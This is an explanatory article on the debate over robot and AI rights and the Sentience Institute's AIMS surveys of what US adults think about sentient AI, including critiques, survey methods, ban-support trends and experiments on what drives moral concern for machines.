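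Their other objection is that the debate draws attention away from people AI harms now. They cite biased policing software, home devices that collect private data, and badly paid workers who label images to train AI systems. In 2019 a delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user named Emily Ackerman from getting off the road onto the pavement. They compare asking whether a ban would violate the robot's rights to "protecting the gun instead of the victim".

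Harris and Anthis reply that academic discussion is growing, which suggests that many scholars think the subject is worthwhile. This argument is weak, because a distraction can also be popular. Harris later noted that academic publishing as a whole has grown exponentially too, so the trend may not be strong evidence of growing interest in this topic in particular.

They also reply that critics ignore the long-term risks in the suffering literature. This reply is stronger, but Birhane and van Dijk have a partial answer. They doubt that machines like us will ever exist, and say that even if they are wrong, their disbelief does less harm than optimism about imaginary futures. That would be true if the worst outcome were a delay in building friendly robots, but it is much less obvious if the worst outcome is suffering on the scale the institute fears. Birhane and van Dijk also don't show that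 work on robot rights has reduced work on bias or privacy, and 294 items in three decades can't have taken much of anyone's attention.

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) make a later version of the objection that is harder to dismiss in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*. They compare robot rights to corporate rights, which they say have given capital more power over workers, consumers and voters. They fear that rights for machines would protect the companies behind them from legal accountability. This is a good reason to be wary of legal personhood for today's products, but it doesn't rule out every form of moral consideration. A law against cruelty to sentient machines could restrict their owners, much as animal welfare laws restrict farmers.

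### The gap in opinion data

Harris and Anthis found only five papers with surveys on whether artificial entities might deserve moral consideration in the future. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%, depending on the question and who answered it. The 70% figure came from members of the World Transhumanist Association, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. It measured support for rights for robots that "think and feel like human beings" and pose no threat. Other surveys used students or online volunteers, so the five papers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

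There were more experiments on how people react to existing machines. In one study in the appendix, 80 children aged five or seven played with a robot dog. Children who believed it moved by itself attributed more feelings to it than those who believed someone was controlling it remotely. Another study found that adults rated robots' capacity for experience about as low as that of rocks, and that people gave more moral consideration to things they thought could experience more. Some effects were fragile. A team led by Wallkötter changed how people saw a robot's mind by describing the robot differently online, but the effect disappeared when people met a real robot.

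The institute began its own national survey in 2021 to help fill the gap.

### How the field has grown

In the 2022 history, Harris found that researchers had often started work on the subject without knowing about each other. The law professor Lawrence Solum wrote an influential article in 1992 on whether an AI could become a legal person, and cited none of the earlier articles on AI rights that Harris had found. In 2005 Christoph Bartneck's team asked people to give a robot electric shocks. The participants showed compassion but continued to the maximum voltage when the experimenter urged them on. A year later Mel Slater's team ran a similar experiment with a virtual human and didn't cite Bartneck. Coeckelbergh and Johnny Søraker developed similar relational theories in the same university department without citing each other.

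Harris thought the field needed its own journals, conferences and research institutes, more contact with neighbouring subjects, and more work on legal rights. Some of this has since happened. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, the non-profit Eleos AI Research held a conference on AI consciousness and welfare, and the Digital Sentience Consortium opened the first large funding call for the area. The AI company Anthropic hired a researcher on AI welfare and gave its chatbot a way to end distressing conversations. The literature on AI suffering is also less isolated than it was. Leonard Dung's *Saving Artificial Minds* argues that preventing AI suffering should be a global priority, and Nathan Rourke wrote a book called *Mind Crime*.

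The newsletter's writers also surveyed experts, most of whom gave at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI already existed in 2025 and at least a 50% chance that it would by 2050. As with the 2021 scores, these estimates may be skewed, because experts who agree to forecast digital minds are probably more open to the idea than most scientists. *AI Welfare*, by the research group MINT, still describes consciousness as the "central fault line" in the debate.

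Growth continued in early 2026, when the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reported talks on AI consciousness and welfare at several conferences. Opposition has also grown. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of AI consciousness and urged developers not to build systems that seem conscious. Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington have introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI. Policymakers elsewhere have mostly ignored the subject. MIT's AI Risk Initiative found that, of 24 kinds of AI risk, governance documents covered AI welfare the least well.

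## The AIMS surveys of what Americans think about sentient AI

The Sentience Institute began its national Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021. The survey covers how US adults think people should treat sentient AI, how dangerous they think AI is, and when they expect machines to be able to feel. According to the best-known results, most Americans with an opinion support a ban on developing sentient AI, and most also think that sentient AI would deserve respect.

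### How the survey works

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave, which 1,232 people answered in late 2021. The polling company Ipsos recruited them using quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the census. The researchers also preregistered the study, publishing their methods and predictions in advance. The questionnaire gave respondents the institute's definition of sentience.

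Many of the items are statements of opinion, for example that the world should outlaw attempts to make AI sentient. Respondents choose one of six answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or "no opinion". They showed more moral consideration for sentient AI than the researchers or forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had predicted. When the institute calls its results "surprisingly high", it means higher than these predictions.

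The institute repeated the survey in 2023 and 2024 with new people each time. In 2023 it added a supplement on AI risk and safety. In 2024 it also gave the survey to people from Prolific, a website researchers use to find participants. The table shows how many people in each sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, excluding those with no opinion.

| Sample | People | Support a ban |
|---|---|---|
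| 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| 2023, main survey | 1,169 | 62% |
| 2023, supplement | 1,099 | 69% |
| 2024, main survey | 1,099 | 66% |
| 2024, Prolific | 1,510 | 57% |

Pauketat mentions another wave and supplement in 2025, but the institute does not appear to have published any results from them yet.

### What changed and what stayed the same

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports statistically significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT between these first two waves. People felt more threatened by AI, thought current AI was better at analytical thinking, and considered sentient AI more likely within 100 years.

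The rise in support for a ban from 58% to 62% narrowly missed statistical significance. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, an earlier version of *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, calculated a p-value of 0.046. If opinion had not changed, a difference at least this large would appear in about 4.6% of surveys. But in 93 comparisons, chance alone would be expected to produce four or five such results. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.1005, just above the cutoff of 0.1.

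The 2024 result makes a real increase more likely. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the change from 58% to 66%, because a rough calculation from the sample sizes gives a margin of error of about five percentage points on that change.

The often-quoted 69% doesn't belong in this trend because it comes from the supplement, which Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) deliberately framed around risk in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. A short Sentience Institute summary with the same title reports the 69% alongside results from the main survey without identifying its source. The two 2023 surveys used the same statement about a ban within a few months of each other, but their results differ by about seven points, nearly as much as the main survey's result changed in three years. The most likely explanation is that the supplement's questions about human extinction and out-of-control AI made people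 more cautious. If so, a few months of alarming news could have a similar effect.

The share of people who believed sentient AI already exists changed little, from about 19% in the main 2023 survey to 17% in 2024, when 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. In 2023, 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient. Expectations about when AI will become sentient may have changed more. Excluding people who thought it would never happen, the median estimate fell from ten years away in 2021 to five in 2023, but this change wasn't statistically significant.

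The institute has also reported that moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023, but the result depends on the questions used. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, down from 75% in 2021, and 38% supported giving it legal rights. Agreement did not change significantly for any of the general statements about sentient AI. The reported rise comes from questions about how much concern people think they should show for eleven kinds of AI, such as video game characters, personal assistants and exact digital copies of human brains. The institute's 2023 report found a significant increase for only one of these, animal-like companion robots, but Anthis and colleagues found a broader rise when they analysed the same data for their paper.

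People may therefore have warmed slightly to some machines without becoming more willing to protect them. Pauketat and colleagues worry that people could treat sentient AI as they treat farmed animals, acknowledging its feelings while denying it legal protection. Already in the first wave, three-quarters of respondents wanted respect for sentient AI, but only about a quarter considered AI welfare one of the world's most important social issues, and few were willing to join a demonstration.

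### Why people might want both protection and a ban

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% of respondents wanted respect for sentient AI and 62% wanted to ban its development. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% wanted both, because the two percentages add up to 133%.

Someone can consistently think that a sentient machine would deserve good treatment and that companies shouldn't build one, just as someone can oppose breeding dogs that will live in pain and still want people to be kind to those that exist. A similar concern for the machines' welfare motivates Metzinger's proposed ban, which partly inspired the survey's questions. Other people may want a ban because they fear what a sentient machine would do to them.

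The survey doesn't include a question about people's reasons, but the correlations suggest that fear is more common. In 2021 the people who favoured bans tended to see AI as a threat and to want it subservient to humans. They showed about as much moral consideration for sentient AI as other people did. In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that more cautious people attributed less mind to chatbots and cared less about how people treated AI.

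Even so, these correlations are weak evidence about the ban on sentient AI. The researchers measured caution by averaging support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Someone who finds cyborgs disturbing would score highly without having thought about suffering. An average can also hide a minority who support the ban on sentient AI for the machines' sake. The institute could find out why people support that ban by asking them to explain their answer.

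People's reasons for supporting the ban matter for the institute's larger argument. If companies broke the ban or built a sentient system by accident, supporters motivated by concern for AI would probably want to protect the system, while those motivated by fear might want to control it or switch it off. In 2021, the more cautious respondents also expected AI welfare to matter less in the future.

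### How far to trust the percentages

The headline figures exclude people who chose "no opinion". In 2021, an average of about 15% of respondents chose it on statements about a ban, so the 58% who supported a ban on sentient AI were roughly 49% of the whole sample. If, for illustration, a fifth of respondents had no opinion in 2024, the 66% would be 53% of the whole sample, which is still a majority. The figures also include people who only "somewhat agree".

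The format may inflate agreement further, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Pauketat and colleagues admit that this may have affected their results, and that the survey "likely implied" that sentient AI was possible. They also left some terms undefined, including "moral circle", which few people outside the field would know. They find it somewhat reassuring that respondents also agreed with unfriendly statements, such as that AI should be subservient to humans, but a person who agrees with everything would agree with those too.

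The institute had a similar problem with its animal survey. In 2017 it found that 47% of US adults agreed with banning slaughterhouses, though only about one person in twenty in the country is vegetarian. Researchers at Oklahoma State University repeated the question in 2018 and also got 47%. But when Dullaghan studied the subject for Rethink Priorities in 2022 with different wording, support was far lower, so the 47% figure may be a poor guide to how people would vote even though it was replicated.

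The comparison isn't exact, because banning slaughterhouses would take meat away from people who eat it every day, whereas most respondents don't know of anything they would lose if sentient AI were banned. Their support for an AI ban may therefore be more sincere, but it is also untested. That support could fall quickly if regulators decided that a popular chatbot might be sentient and told its owner to shut it down.

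Results also vary with who is surveyed. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that the two 2024 samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, felt less threatened by it, and were less likely to think that sentient AI already exists (11% versus 17%).

Prolific users know more about AI, and 64% of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the main sample. The data don't suggest that this explains their lower concern, because people with more exposure to AI generally showed more concern. Differences in age, politics, income and other measured traits explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers can't simply adjust Prolific results to match the general public.

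The main sample resembles the US population more closely than the Prolific sample does, especially in education and income, which is a good reason to prefer its figures. But its members scored higher than Prolific users on almost everything, including both concern for AI and fear of it, even though people who scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other in the 2023 supplement. We would expect this if more of the main sample agreed with statements out of habit. People in both groups may also have overstated their reading, since 15% of the main sample and 32% of Prolific users said they had read a book about AI ethics or moral status. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, the institute declined to say which sample was better and estimated that Ipsos costs 40–50% more than Prolific.

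### How the results compare with other surveys

Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults about legal protection for nine groups, including animals, corporations and people who will live in the far future. About a third would give sentient AI legal personhood in at least some cases, the lowest share for any group. This is close to the 38% in AIMS who supported legal rights, though the questions were different. In both surveys, people gave sentient AI a lower priority than animals or the environment. Such rankings are probably more reliable than any single percentage, because respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements raises the scores of every group.

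*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler and colleagues, reports the views of AI researchers and the US public. Respondents gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the median member of the public gave a 5% chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024. This is consistent with the 17% in AIMS who said that sentient AI already existed, since a minority can be convinced while the typical person thinks it very unlikely. Subjective experience is also a broader idea than sentience, which makes the low estimate more striking.

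Ladak and the psychologist Lucius Caviola have studied people's reluctance to believe that a computer could ever feel. Research on this scepticism has relied on participants from Prolific. It is hard to say which way that would skew the results, because Prolific users were less likely than the main AIMS sample to think that sentient AI exists, but slightly more likely to think it possible (41% against 35%).

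### What makes people care about an AI

Experiments are better than surveys at showing what causes people's concern for AI. In a study published in 2024, Ladak, Harris and Anthis had 1,163 people judge descriptions of AI systems that varied in eleven features. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers compare the influence of several features at once. All eleven made harming the AI seem more wrong. A human-like body had one of the largest effects, as did signs of good intentions towards others, such as cooperating and recognising emotions. This suggests that people may feel less concern for the beings that worry the institute most, suffering programs hidden inside larger ones, because they would have no body and no chance to show good intentions.

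In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tried to separate autonomy from sentience, which usually go together in science fiction. They ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults from Prolific, who read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze entered the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time. Other participants read that Corion lacked these abilities. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

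The first experiment tested only autonomy and the second only sentience. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Reaction | Effect of autonomy (254 people) | Effect of sentience (256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| People should treat AI well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
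| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AI may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

Both descriptions greatly changed how people saw Corion's mind but had much smaller effects on their moral views about AI in general, perhaps because the story was short and about only one machine.

In the last two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, Corion could have sentience, autonomy, both or neither. In the third, sentience explained about 4% of the variation in how well people thought AI should be treated, and autonomy about 1%. In the fourth, each explained about 2%. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience matters more, and their average effect across all four experiments was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. But those averages include the very large effects on how people saw Corion's mind, so they are a poor measure of the effects on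 moral concern, where the difference between sentience and autonomy was small and inconsistent.

In the largest experiment, people showed the least concern after reading about a Corion that could neither feel nor act for itself. Either ability raised concern, but having both didn't raise it further. This is partly encouraging for the institute, because it suggests that people can care about a machine that feels but can't act for itself. But people also showed some concern for a machine that acts for itself without feeling anything, which the sentience criterion doesn't justify.

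Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, while sentience did so only in the second. Autonomy did not affect support for bans, but sentience raised it in the second experiment and lowered it in the third. The researchers suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release, or the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience" in the third experiment, might explain the reversal. They removed the labels for the fourth experiment, and sentience no longer affected support. Since the researchers used the same three bans as in AIMS, the results may again reflect views on cyborgs as much as views on machines that suffer.
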